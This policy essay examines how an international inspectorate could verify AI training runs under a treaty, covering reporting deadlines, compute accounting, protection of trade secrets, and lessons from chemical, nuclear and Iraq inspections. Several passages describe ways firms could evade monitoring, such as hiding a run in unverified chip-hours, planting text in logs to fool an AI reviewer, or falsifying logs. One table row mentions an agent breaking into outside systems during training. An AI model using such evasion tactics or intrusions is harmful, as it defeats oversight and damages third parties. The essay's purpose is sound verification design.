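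Deliberate delay is also a bigger risk than ordinary slowness. In the 60-day example, a government would have to hold up the report and the visit for a total of 37 days to outlast the run. Some chemical declarations have arrived far later than that, apparently without anyone trying to hide anything. An average forwarding time of a week would therefore offer little assurance if a state could take two months over the one run that mattered.

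### Direct powers can also be slow

The European Commission took between 19 and 28 months to impose each of its three fines on online platforms, even though it dealt with the firms directly and not through national governments. It spent most of that time gathering evidence and giving the firms a chance to reply. Direct access can give an inspectorate evidence sooner, but it may not much shorten the dispute over what that evidence means.

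Chemical inspections show the same difference on a smaller scale. After a routine visit, inspectors have ten days to write their report, and the OPCW's Director-General must receive it, with any comments from the state, within 30 days. If these deadlines applied under the direct rules with two weeks to report, inspectors would be on site on day 23 and the Director-General would receive the finished report around day 54, with six days of the run left. Writing up the findings would take three times as many days as the government used in the routed example.

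An AI treaty could shorten this stage by copying the rule that a challenge inspection team must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base. Letting the inspectorate order a pause before it settles the whole case would also help. TikTok suspended its rewards feature within two days once the Commission threatened emergency measures. A pause would be expensive for an AI developer because thousands of chips might stand idle, so firms would reasonably want a quick appeal.

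### Reports before the run starts

Reporting in advance saves more time than any other change. In the direct example, moving the report from two weeks after the run starts to five days before saves 19 days. The same change under state-routed rules would save at least as much, because the government could forward the report before the run began.

There are fairly strong precedents for requiring advance notice. Besides the five-day rule for newly planned work, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 180 days' notice before a new Schedule 1 facility opens. Before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border, the sending and receiving states must normally each notify the OPCW at least 30 days ahead. An AI treaty could require the same of state A and state B, so that one state's notice would alert the inspectorate if the other gave none. The AI Act already comes close to requiring advance notice, since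 the European Commission tells providers to notify it when they are developing a model with systemic risk.

Requiring notice five days before a training run starts would address most of the objections firms would raise. By then, a firm has usually reserved the chips and knows roughly what it will do with them. Firms would object more to filing months ahead, because they may postpone a run, restart it after a fault or abandon it in the second week. An early notice would also reveal a firm's schedule to anyone who obtained it.

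Early notice of a run doesn't give anyone the power to stop it. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state must normally announce a large export of nuclear material at least two weeks before preparing it for shipping, so that inspectors can measure and seal it. But the IAEA may not delay the shipment. A treaty meant to prevent dangerous runs would have to make firms wait for the inspectorate's answer before starting, and set a deadline for that answer so that the inspectorate couldn't block a run indefinitely by not replying.

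### Deadlines for governments

Drafters can also limit how long a government may take. American law on the Additional Protocol shows how a government can forward a request within a short notice period. The IAEA sends its request to the government, as Kerr and Nikitin note. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, the US government must send the site's owner or operator written notice "as soon as possible" after hearing from the IAEA, and access may begin only after it has done so. If officials can't deliver the notice in person, they may post it at the site. But "as soon as possible" sets no number of hours, so a slow official would break no clear rule.

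Warning the operator doesn't have to add time either. The 2008 version of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *§ 75.13 Verification* gave nuclear operators at least three days' warning of an IAEA visit to verify information about their plant. The model agreement gives the state at least a week's notice of such visits, so the operator's three days can fall within that week.

States can give other approvals long before a visit. A state has 30 days to accept or reject an inspector whom the IAEA proposes. The same wait would use up half of the 60-day run if an AI inspectorate proposed inspectors only when it needed them. It could instead have a pool of inspectors accepted, and their visas issued, as soon as a state joined.

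A 48-hour limit on forwarding, for example, would reduce the seven days in the routed example to two. It would do less against a government that was stalling, although the inspectorate could treat the missed deadline as a breach. If the firm sent its report to the government and the inspectorate at the same time, there would be no forwarding delay, but the government would still have a say over entry.

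### Automatic logs

Inspectors would not have to wait for anyone's report if they had a continuous record of what chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to produce one. Chips could log their own activity, separate devices could intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors could measure power use. Inspectors could use each record to check the firm's account of its computing.

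Scher and Thiergart explain how inspectors could use such records for "compute accounting". The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and inspectors verify as many entries as they can. The operator then has to show that the unverified hours are too few for a banned run.

Verifying enough chip-hours to rule out a hidden run could be demanding. The 60-day run uses 4,800 chips for 1,440 hours, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips supplies 14.4 million chip-hours over 60 days, so if inspectors verified 60% of those hours, too few would remain for the run. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, they would have to verify more than 95%. A firm could also spread the run across the unverified hours of several data centres. But inspectors could add up the hours every week, so they could see unexplained hours accumulating before day 60.

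A different method would make a banned run impractical from the start. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into small clusters, of 128 for example, with fast connections inside each cluster and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry a model's answers to users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when they train a big model together. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring. It would suit data centres that run finished models, but would be no use for supervising a permitted training run.

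Baker and colleagues note that many of these tools have yet to be built or tested against determined cheats. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that one type of secure device attached to existing chips could be designed and tested in less than two years, but that most approaches would need years of research. They suggest that inspectors could meanwhile visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Inspectors need access for such visits, so the choice between direct and state-routed entry matters more when the technology can do less.

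Automatic logs reduce routing delay only if they go straight to the inspectorate. A log that passes through a national authority's server can be delayed there like any other report, although digital fingerprints taken when the log is recorded would reveal later changes.

### What inspectors can still catch afterwards

Inspectors who arrive late can still learn a great deal if the firm has kept its training data, its code and intermediate versions of the model. They could repeat parts of the declared run in a data centre that both sides trust, then compare the results with what the firm saved. This would expose many false statements about the code, the data or the amount of computing. But someone would have to build the trusted data centre, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

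Detecting a violation late is different from being able to reverse it, as the table shows.

| Violation | Could inspectors detect it after the run? | Could anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm used more computing than it declared | Probably, from complete logs | Yes, by deleting the model, if no copies have left the firm |
| The firm used forbidden data or methods | Often, by repeating parts of the run | Yes, on the same condition |
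| The firm skipped a required safety test | Yes, because the test records are missing | Yes, by testing the model before release |
| The firm trained in an undeclared data centre | Only with outside evidence, such as chip sales or an insider's report | Only if inspectors can find the model and every copy |
| An agent broke into outside systems during training | Often, from logs or the victim | No, though the victim may be able to repair the damage |
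| Someone stole the model | Sometimes | No |

A state-routed system can handle the first three violations even if forwarding takes several weeks, as long as the firm must preserve its records from the first day. The duty has to start that early because the chips keep no trace of past runs. Challenge inspections under the chemical convention are a rough model for preserving evidence. The state must start recording vehicles that leave the site no later than 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country. A model can leave the site over a network cable, so an AI treaty would need to protect logs and record outgoing data from the moment the state received notice.

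Shorter reporting deadlines don't help with an undeclared data centre, because nobody files a report. The inspectorate has to learn of the site from a whistleblower, a satellite image or a gap in chip sales records, and it may learn late in the training run. Waiting for a government to approve a visit then leaves inspectors even less time before the run ends, so standing consent to enter at short notice would save the most time at undeclared sites.

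## How an inspectorate can protect firms' secrets

Inspectors who can enter an AI firm at short notice may see its most valuable secrets before staff have time to put them away. Firms worry that those secrets will reach a competitor or a foreign intelligence service. Governments share this worry and sometimes cite it as a reason to keep inspectors out. In 2001, this worry helped end seven years of negotiations on checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

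### What a leak would cost

A model's weights are usually the most damaging secret to lose, because anyone who copies them gets a working model without paying to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and could be sent over a connection of 10 gigabits a second in about 27 minutes. The thief still needs many chips to run the model, but can train away its safeguards, and the owner cannot recover every copy.

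An inspector could memorise a training method that fits on one page, so searching bags at the door wouldn't keep it secret. A competitor would need its own chips and probably months of work to profit from the method, but the owner might never learn why the competitor had caught up.

| Secret | Who could use it | How soon it does harm | Would inspectors need a copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone with enough chips | Within hours | Rarely, if they can test the model where it is |
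| Training methods | Competing developers | After months | No, though they may need to read about them |
| Training data | Competitors, and people suing over copyright | After months or years | Samples would often be enough |
| Customer records | Criminals, spies and the customers' own competitors | At once, mostly to the customers | Hardly ever |
| Failed safety tests | Attackers looking for weaknesses | Until the firm fixes the fault | Often, since these are what they came to check |

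Baker and colleagues also treat models, data and code as the information that most needs protecting. They point out that checking compliance with AI rules largely means identifying which models, data and code a firm used, so inspectors have to examine what firms most want to hide. A rule that limited only computing power would be easier to check without exposing secrets, because chip counts and power records reveal much less.

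### The confidentiality rules of existing regimes

The Chemical Weapons Convention's detailed rules on secrecy are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Inspectors may not record information they come across by accident if it has no bearing on compliance. OPCW staff may see confidential information only if they need it for their work. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and their general duty not to disclose secrets continues after that. The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about activities in that state.

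The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) sorts confidential information into three levels. "Restricted" covers information whose release would harm the convention, a state or a company. "Protected" covers information whose release would cause substantial damage, which might include unpublished details of a production process. "Highly Protected" covers information whose release would cause serious damage, which might include a list of a plant's customers and the quantities each one bought. The state that supplies the information chooses the level, but may not use secrecy to hide a violation. Under direct access, the firm would need a similar right to classify what it hands over.

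During the visit, the state can use managed access to protect secrets, as long as it still demonstrates that it is complying. At an AI firm, this might mean covering the screens of a team that serves customers while leaving the training logs open to inspectors.

INFCIRC/153, the model for nuclear safeguards agreements, obliges the IAEA to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets it learns through inspections. Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, but the arrangements must not prevent inspectors from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared nuclear material.

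Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission, national regulators and everyone else involved in applying the act to keep trade secrets, including source code, confidential. It makes an exception for some disclosures that EU trade secrets law permits, such as those by whistleblowers acting in the public interest. Regulators and the others covered may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it. Early deletion makes sense for a single case, but it would be awkward for a permanent inspectorate that wanted to compare this year's training records with last year's.

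### What a firm can do after a leak

International organisations generally have immunity from national courts, so that a host government can't use its judges to put pressure on them. The immunity also means that a firm can't simply sue. If an OPCW inspector leaked the secrets of a chemical company, the case would go roughly like this:

1. The company complains to its own government, because it can't start a case at the OPCW itself.
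2. The government makes a written allegation, which the OPCW's Director-General must investigate.
3. If the inspector is at fault, the Director-General imposes a penalty. For someone who has already left, this can be a written censure, a ban on future employment or the loss of financial entitlements.
4. If the breach is serious, the Director-General may also waive the inspector's immunity, so that a national court can hear a case.
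5. If the government is still dissatisfied, it can turn to the Confidentiality Commission, whose 20 members come in equal numbers from the OPCW's five regional groups. The commission tries to mediate, and if that fails it writes a report that binds nobody.

A company may get no compensation if an inspector leaks its secrets. Under the annex, the OPCW "shall not be held liable" for breaches of confidentiality by its staff, and its policy leaves compensation to the member states. The United States lets companies claim compensation from its government, but a company elsewhere may have to sue the inspector, who is unlikely to be able to pay for a lost trade secret.

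The Confidentiality Commission seems to have had few real cases. In 2018 the OPCW's deputy head described the commission's members as ready to act "if called upon" (OPCW, 2018). Six years later, Melono (2024) used the same phrase in *Opening Statement to the Twenty-Sixth Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission*, before the members practised on a mock case. So few cases could mean that leaks are rare, or that companies don't discover them or can't persuade a government to complain.

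The EU offers firms more. Its treaties require it to compensate for damage that its institutions and staff unlawfully cause, and companies can sue it in the EU's own courts. In 1985 the Court of Justice held the Commission partly liable to Stanley Adams, an informant whose identity it had failed to protect from his former employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche.

An AI treaty that gave inspectors direct access should probably let firms bring their own claims before a tribunal. The treaty's members would also have to guarantee any compensation awarded, since a leaked model could cost its owner far more than an inspectorate could pay from its annual budget.

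### Known leaks and attempted thefts

The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) describes the organization's best-documented breach, which came from inside. In 2018 an OPCW team was investigating an alleged chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. An inspector with a minor supporting role decided to write his own assessment of two cylinders found there. Although the team's leader had told him not to contact outsiders, he gave some university professors a USB drive that he claimed held only public material. Investigators later found files classified "Highly Protected" on it.

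The assessment appeared on a website in May 2019. The investigators couldn't establish who had sent it there. The inspector refused to cooperate, as did a former colleague who had kept discussing the case with staff after leaving. The OPCW called both men's breaches deliberate and serious. Russian and Syrian supporters hailed the men as whistle-blowers, according to the news report *Chemical weapons agency employees leaked information, inquiry finds*.

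The Douma files belonged to an investigation, and no comparable leak of a company's secrets by an OPCW inspector seems to have become public. But the inspector walked out with the files on a USB drive even though he had signed a secrecy agreement and knew the rules, and a slightly bigger drive could hold the weights of a leading AI model.

Outsiders have also targeted an inspectorate. On 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence, with British help, disrupted an operation against the OPCW by officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service (the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* gives the date). The officers had travelled to The Hague to get close to their target. At the time, the OPCW was checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury.

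According to Duncan's *Minister for Europe statement* for the British government, the officers planned to travel on to a Swiss laboratory in Spiez that works for the OPCW. GRU hackers in Russia also targeted the OPCW's computers that April, and in May they sent its employees emails that impersonated the Swiss authorities. Russia denied the accusations. If the British account is right, a member state attacked the inspectorate it belonged to and planned to send officers to the outside laboratory as well. An AI inspectorate that hired outside evaluators would have to protect them as carefully as itself.

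An inspectorate also relies on its host country for protection. The Netherlands is responsible for protecting the OPCW's headquarters, as the OPCW (2018) acknowledged when it thanked the Dutch for their help. After intruders entered the main building in December 2021, the OPCW began to strengthen the entrances. Three years later, the headquarters still needed €6 million of work to meet the UN's minimum standards for physical security, according to the OPCW (2025), and hackers were still aiming sophisticated attacks at its staff, so few AI firms would want their model weights stored there.

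Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. Companies may well have improved since then, but an inspectorate should still be judged by how much it adds to the risks firms already run.

### How trade secrets helped to sink the biological weapons protocol

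By 2001 negotiators had a 210-page draft protocol that would have added declarations and site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it on 25 July 2001. The American negotiator gave two main reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001): the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, and it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk".

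These objections conflicted, because wider access for inspectors would have made the protocol better at verification but worse at protecting secrets. American drug companies had pressed for strong managed access, and the resulting limits on inspectors added to officials' doubts that the protocol would catch any violators.

The companies had not opposed all monitoring. *Industry's Role, Concerns, and Interests* records that PhRMA, their association, wanted a system based on due process and the presumption of innocence, and refused to support a "poorly conceived" one. The companies were wary partly because the US State Department had mishandled a 1994 visit to a Pfizer plant that it coordinated. That episode weakens the idea that firms always feel safer when their own government's officials are present.

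The protocol also gave governments a say in inspections. Under managed-access rules described in a joint paper by the Federation of American Scientists and PhRMA, the visiting team would first negotiate with the visited state over what the team could see. The state could protect whatever it thought necessary, but had to make every reasonable effort to answer the team's questions in some other way. The United States rejected the protocol anyway, so routing inspections through the state does not by itself make them acceptable to a government worried about secrets.

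The failure had causes besides trade secrets. According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction, a US government review found 37 serious problems with the draft, and officials were also worried about their own biodefence research. Other countries considered the draft flawed but a reasonable balance. The chemical treaty may also have been an unhelpful model. Dando and Whitby (2025) quote Mahley's later complaint that it had been an "albatross" around the neck of the negotiations.

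Mock inspections described in an Arms Control Association article had also gone badly. The visits made the teams less confident that a legal facility was complying, because legitimate vaccine production looks so much like weapons work. Inspectors at an AI firm who saw only a few rooms and a page of redacted logs might likewise become more suspicious, because a permitted training run and a forbidden one use the same chips and much of the same code.

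CSIS (2004), a Washington think tank, reported that an earlier group of industry experts had rejected the prevailing view that effective monitoring must compromise trade or defence secrets. More than a dozen senior scientists and managers then drew up detailed plans for trial inspections. This is encouraging, but plans are weaker evidence than a protocol in force would have been.

### Does a national authority keep secrets safer?

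If verification goes through the national government, officials can remove sensitive details before any information leaves the country. They may also know better than a foreign inspector which details a hostile state would find useful.

But the authority then holds its own copy of the information. It could pass a training method to the military or a state-backed competitor, or use a firm's records against it in a tax or competition case. This matters more when the state only hosts the data centre, because the firm's home state can usually demand the information anyway. In the example of the 60-day run, routing everything through both governments would give state B's officials a state A firm's papers, which they might otherwise never have seen.

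Governments also mishandle confidential information. The OPCW counted 25 such incidents involving member states in 2023, and 10 in 2024, after it had trained national authorities. These were not proven leaks, and without a matching count for the OPCW's own staff, the figures can't show whether governments or the inspectorate are more careful.

The risk of a leak rises with the number of governments and other bodies that hold a confidential document. As a rough illustration, suppose 20 states join an AI treaty, and each holder has an independent 2% chance of leaking the document in a given year. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

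| Who receives the document | Holders outside the firm | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The inspectorate only | 1 | 2% |
| State A, then the inspectorate | 2 | 4% |
| States A and B, then the inspectorate | 3 | 6% |
| The inspectorate and all 20 members | 21 | 35% |

Choosing one route over the other adds one or two holders of a firm's secrets, while sending copies to every member state adds about twenty. Under the chemical treaty, the OPCW routinely provides states' declarations to the other members. The IAEA generally may not pass what it learns to other states, though its Board can see the information it needs. An AI treaty would do better to follow the nuclear rule, at least for anything more sensitive than the existence of a training run.

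A powerful state may guard its files much better than an international body can. Suppose state A has a 1% chance of leaking the document and the inspectorate has a 5% chance. If the firm sends the document straight to the inspectorate, the risk of a leak is 5%. If the document passes through state A first, the risk rises to almost 6%, because either could leak it. If state A keeps the document, the risk falls to 1%, but the inspectorate learns nothing from it. A national authority therefore makes a secret safer only by withholding it from the inspectorate, and inspectors may need that information as evidence.

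### Checking without taking the secret away

Secrets are safest if they never leave the firm, and inspectors can still check a good deal there. The oldest method is to read sensitive papers on the premises. The OPCW's policy lets a plant keep its process diagrams, site plans and customer lists and show them only during the inspection. INFCIRC/153 lets inspectors examine especially sensitive design information inside the country without taking it away. For AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing some material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement.

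Reading on site has two weaknesses. Inspectors can remember what they read, and the firm can alter the files between visits. Inspectors could detect any alteration if they took a digital fingerprint of each file away with them.

Inspectors can also test a model by sending it tasks and recording the answers while the weights stay on the firm's machines. Belfield calls this "structured access", though he thinks some tests may require the weights themselves. The inspectors need to know that the firm hasn't substituted a tamer model. A fingerprint of the weights would also help here, provided they could confirm which file the machine had loaded. A competitor with enough of the answers could train an imitation, so a treaty could limit how many the inspectors keep. Agreeing on such terms can be slow, as the months of talks over Claude Mythos showed.

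A stricter method is to let software read the secrets. Brundage and colleagues propose using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. In an extension of this idea, a program that both sides had examined could run on an isolated computer at the firm, read the complete training logs and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". Each verdict reveals at most one bit, and the two-terabyte file of weights contains 16 trillion bits, so even a thousand verdicts would reveal almost none of it.

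Even a one-bit answer can reveal a valuable secret if the question is "Did the firm use this technique?", so both sides would have to agree on the questions in advance. The software could also be wrong, or the firm could mislead an AI reviewer by planting text in its logs. A firm told only that it was "not compliant" would reasonably ask why, and a human might have to read the logs to find out.

Cryptography could in principle remove the need to trust the reviewer with a firm's secrets. The firm would first give the inspectorate a fingerprint of its training log. Later it would produce a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about the log is true (for example, that the run used fewer than 10²⁶ operations) without revealing anything else in the log. The inspectorate could check the proof against the fingerprint without seeing the log.

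Such a proof shows only that the statement is true of the log the firm submitted. If the firm falsified the log from the start, the proof would still be valid. Producing the proof also usually takes far more computing than the original calculation, which is a serious obstacle when that calculation is a training run lasting months.

Trusted hardware could tie the log to what the chips actually did, but Baker and colleagues describe unsolved problems with each type. Security features inside a chip are only as reliable as the chip's supplier. A device that intercepts the data passing between chips has access to a great deal of secret material, so both sides would have to vet it. Sensors that measure power use reveal less, but inspectors would probably need a separate, trusted group of computers to check the firm's account against the readings. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance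 for audits of AI firms, and in January 2026 they judged the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the firm only at the highest level.

Until the technology improves, inspectors will sometimes have to look at firms' secrets directly. A treaty could make them start with the check that reveals least and go further only if questions remain. If the chip records showed hours of use that nobody could explain, the inspectors could read the logs on site, and if the logs didn't explain the use either, they could question the engineers and test the model. The firm would know in advance what each step would expose, and could often avoid the next step by giving a better explanation.

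## Whose findings other governments would believe

Even if inspectors reach a firm in time and keep its secrets, rival governments still have to believe their findings. The inspected state must also believe that the inspectors aren't spies, and firms must believe that inspectors treat their competitors just as strictly.

A finding tends to be more convincing when it goes against the interests of whoever reports it. If state A's national authority announces that state A's leading AI firm broke the treaty, hardly anyone will doubt it, because the authority had strong reasons to keep quiet. A rival will give much less weight to an announcement that the firm complied. People will believe inspectors from a rival state when they clear the firm, but may suspect them of inventing any violation they report.

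As a rough illustration, suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the firm cheated. State A's authority would detect 90% of violations, but the rival expects it to hide half of what it finds, which leaves 55% of violations unreported. An international inspectorate would detect only 70% but report them all, leaving 30% unreported. If neither ever accuses an innocent firm, the rival's remaining suspicion after a clean report is

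0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8)

where *m* is the share of violations that go unreported. That comes to about 12% for the authority and 7% for the inspectorate. The authority knows more, but its clean report is less reassuring. To match the inspectorate, it would have to convince the rival that it hides no more than about 22% of the violations it finds.

### Who inspects whom in existing agreements

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, more than 20 teams spent two days looking for lessons for AI in the centre's data, according to its *AMC Data*. Two of the teams studied the same 99 verification mechanisms, from agreements dated 1959 to 2015, to see who does the inspecting.

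*Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%), compared with 53% of multilateral ones. Bodies created by the treaty did the inspecting in 26% of multilateral mechanisms, and existing outside bodies did so in 21%. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) puts the combined share for these two kinds of body at 47.4% of multilateral mechanisms and 4.9% of bilateral ones.

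Part of the reason is probably that mutual inspection requires more teams as more states join. Two states that inspect each other need two teams. If 20 states joined an AI treaty and three of them had leading AI firms, each of those three could expect teams from the 19 other members, or 57 teams in all. A single inspectorate could send three. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. That seems right, though Russia still accused the OPCW of assigning blame too quickly in Syria.

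Institutions also do the inspecting in 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, the most adversarial kind of checking, compared with only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that institutional credibility matters. But the data seem to record what agreements provide for, whether or not it has ever happened. The OPCW's challenge inspections, for example, have never been used.

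These are quick analyses, and past practice doesn't show which design works best. The figures record which inspectors negotiators chose, not how much cheating those inspectors caught or whether anyone believed them. An agreement with many mechanisms is also counted many times. The two teams drew different advice from the same data. In the near term, Chennery and colleagues would prioritise bilateral arrangements for overseeing AI labs, while preparing for an international inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges won't be enough and want a new, purpose-built organisation.

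### American monitors in Votkinsk and Soviet monitors in Utah

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how two rivals can inspect each other for years without a neutral body. It banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which a factory in the closed city of Votkinsk was still assembling. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar railway cars, so the Americans worried that a banned missile might leave the factory looking like a permitted one.

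The treaty let each side station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the inspectors could patrol the perimeter and check what came out, but could not enter the plant. At Votkinsk, the Americans could scan railway cars big enough to hold a banned missile. An SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and an SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so a difference of 20 centimetres could distinguish the two missiles. Eight times a year, the Americans could also have a missile's canister opened and look inside.

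The United States made no comparable missile, but for reciprocity it opened a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, to Soviet inspectors. The plant belonged to a private company, Hercules, and the history published by the Federation of American Scientists calls the right to monitor it "extraordinary". Hercules had to train its employees in security and help put up a two-mile fence. The inspectors, accompanied by American escorts, watched the 400 to 500 vehicles that passed through each week, at first measuring large cargoes with a tape and a rod.

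According to the US defence agency DTRA, monitoring at both sites continued until 31 May 2001, nearly a decade after the Soviet Union dissolved. Each government relied on its own people and mostly on its own instruments. Each also had a reason to treat the other's inspectors well, because its own inspectors were on the other's territory. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating their colleagues in Utah, and a joint commission dealt with disputes, as the Federation of American Scientists also records.

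This precedent has two weaknesses when applied to AI. Other countries had to take the word of Washington or Moscow, which was acceptable in a treaty between two parties but would not satisfy 20 parties. The inspections were also unusually easy to do from outside, since a missile stage needs a railway car. Inspectors outside an AI firm's fence would learn very little, because a model can leave over a cable and a dangerous model can be the same size as a harmless one.

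### Rival inspectors inside AI firms

In August 2026, Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety proposed "whole-lab inspection" in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* as a way to verify a joint slowdown by the United States and China. Each country's inspectors would work inside the other's leading AI firms. They could walk around the offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use, but could not change anything.

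Much of the monitoring inspectors would need already exists. Choussat and Khoja say that most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments, so a company could give inspectors access to these records. AI agents could search the logs for suspicious activity. Inspectors could then check rules that are hard to verify from outside, such as a ban on AI systems carrying out AI research by themselves.

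One objection to direct access is that Chinese officials would see every secret of the American firms, and American officials would see every secret of the Chinese firms. Choussat and Khoja reply that this would not change much, because such secrets leak anyway. Employees move between firms, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal chat. A foreign state can bribe or threaten insiders, break into networks, or hide spyware in hardware before it is delivered. If one country raced ahead, its rival would therefore soon catch up using stolen methods.

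Firms probably can't keep a determined state out altogether. But spies get fragments, often late, and can't ask the engineers what they mean. An inspector based at the firm would see the whole research programme as it happened, including failed experiments. If espionage already gave each government that clear a view, neither would need inspectors to verify the slowdown.

A secret is also worth less while both sides have agreed not to race. But if the agreement collapses, inspectors will still remember what they read, and the side with the better methods will have given away more. That side would know this before signing. Choussat and Khoja answer that fear of what advanced AI might do could become strong enough to make the exchange worthwhile. That is possible, but the proposal then depends on a level of political will that, as they acknowledge, doesn't exist yet.

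Classified work is another difficulty. A reader of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on the forum LessWrong objected that inspectors would never see classified sites, and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage in such an important technology. The reply was that chip factories are hard to hide, so a rival would know roughly how many chips were missing and could use pressure or even sabotage until the state opened the site. This might deter a secret project, but it is at odds with the aim of reducing the risk of conflict, and in Iran inspections stopped when the bombing began.

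The hardware firm Amodo prefers to let inspectors see much less. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) proposes that the two sides agree on a few narrow claims, such as that certain chips are only running finished models, and make those claims checkable without revealing weights, training data or customer data. This would be far easier for a rival to accept. But Amodo is still building a pilot, while human inspectors could start as soon as governments agreed, so whole-lab inspection would be most useful if a slowdown became urgent before the technology was ready.

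### How intelligence services used the UN inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and longer-range missiles. On paper, its inspectors could go anywhere in the country without the government's approval. Governments lent UNSCOM much of its staff, partly because the Council didn't want a permanent bureaucracy, as UNSCOM's first head, Rolf Ekeus, explained in Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000).

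In January 1999 the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services. UNSCOM had asked for this help because those services were hiding the weapons it was looking for. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* (1999), the United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepted information relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Newspapers reported that some of the information had helped choose targets for the American and British air strikes of December 1998. Officials blamed Iraq for using the same institutions to guard both its weapons and its regime.

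A second operation, which The Washington Post reported that March, had no such excuse. American technicians maintained the equipment that sent pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its office in Baghdad, and they had reportedly hidden antennas in it to listen to Iraqi military commanders. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, notes that UNSCOM reportedly didn't know, and that the eavesdropping had nothing to do with banned weapons. A White House spokesman acknowledged gathering intelligence but said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

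Iraq had hidden weapons programmes from the start, and it had blocked inspections in August 1998 and monitoring that October, months before these reports of spying, so it would be wrong to blame the spying for the end of the inspections. But the reports gave Iraq's accusations a factual basis and added to Russia's case for abolishing UNSCOM. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC.

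Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, set stricter rules. In Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* (2000), he said that governments could give his inspectors intelligence but would get none in return, and that he would dismiss anyone who secretly worked for another agency. He still wanted intelligence from governments because defectors go to them rather than to inspectors. He also accepted that his staff might have to tell intelligence services what UNMOVIC was interested in, so even this arrangement would give governments some information.

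An AI inspectorate would face the same temptation, with more valuable secrets in reach. Its equivalent of the camera link might be a device that records traffic between chips. A contract forbidding inspectors to spy would be no protection if the device's maker had built in a second function. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, usefully discusses how to make research on verification tools trusted by both sides. Each government is more likely to trust a device that its own engineers helped to design and test.

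A state can send people to watch inspectors whether access is direct or routed through its government. The problem at UNSCOM had more to do with who employed the staff and supplied the equipment.

Inspectors could also come from countries with less to gain. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that a country with leading AI firms would be less trusted as a verifier, because it could be lenient with its own firms or use inspections to study their rivals. It recommends Australia, which has no such firms, but concedes that Beijing is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral. A country without leading firms has fewer people who have trained a leading model, so its inspectors might have to learn from the firms they inspect.

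### Inspectors who may want a job at the firm

Regulators sometimes come to favour the industry they supervise, which economists call capture. Even without bribery, an inspector who depends on a firm's engineers to explain its systems may gradually adopt their view of what is safe, and one who hopes to work there may avoid offending the firm. The risk is unusually high in AI because so few firms build the most capable models that offending two or three of them could rule out a large share of an inspector's future jobs.

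Pay makes this worse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and say that senior machine-learning engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the best-paid inspector could nearly quadruple their salary by moving to the bottom of the engineers' range. The OPCW also limits employment to seven years, and already loses experienced people as a result. If an AI inspectorate had a similar limit, every inspector would start work knowing they would soon need another job.

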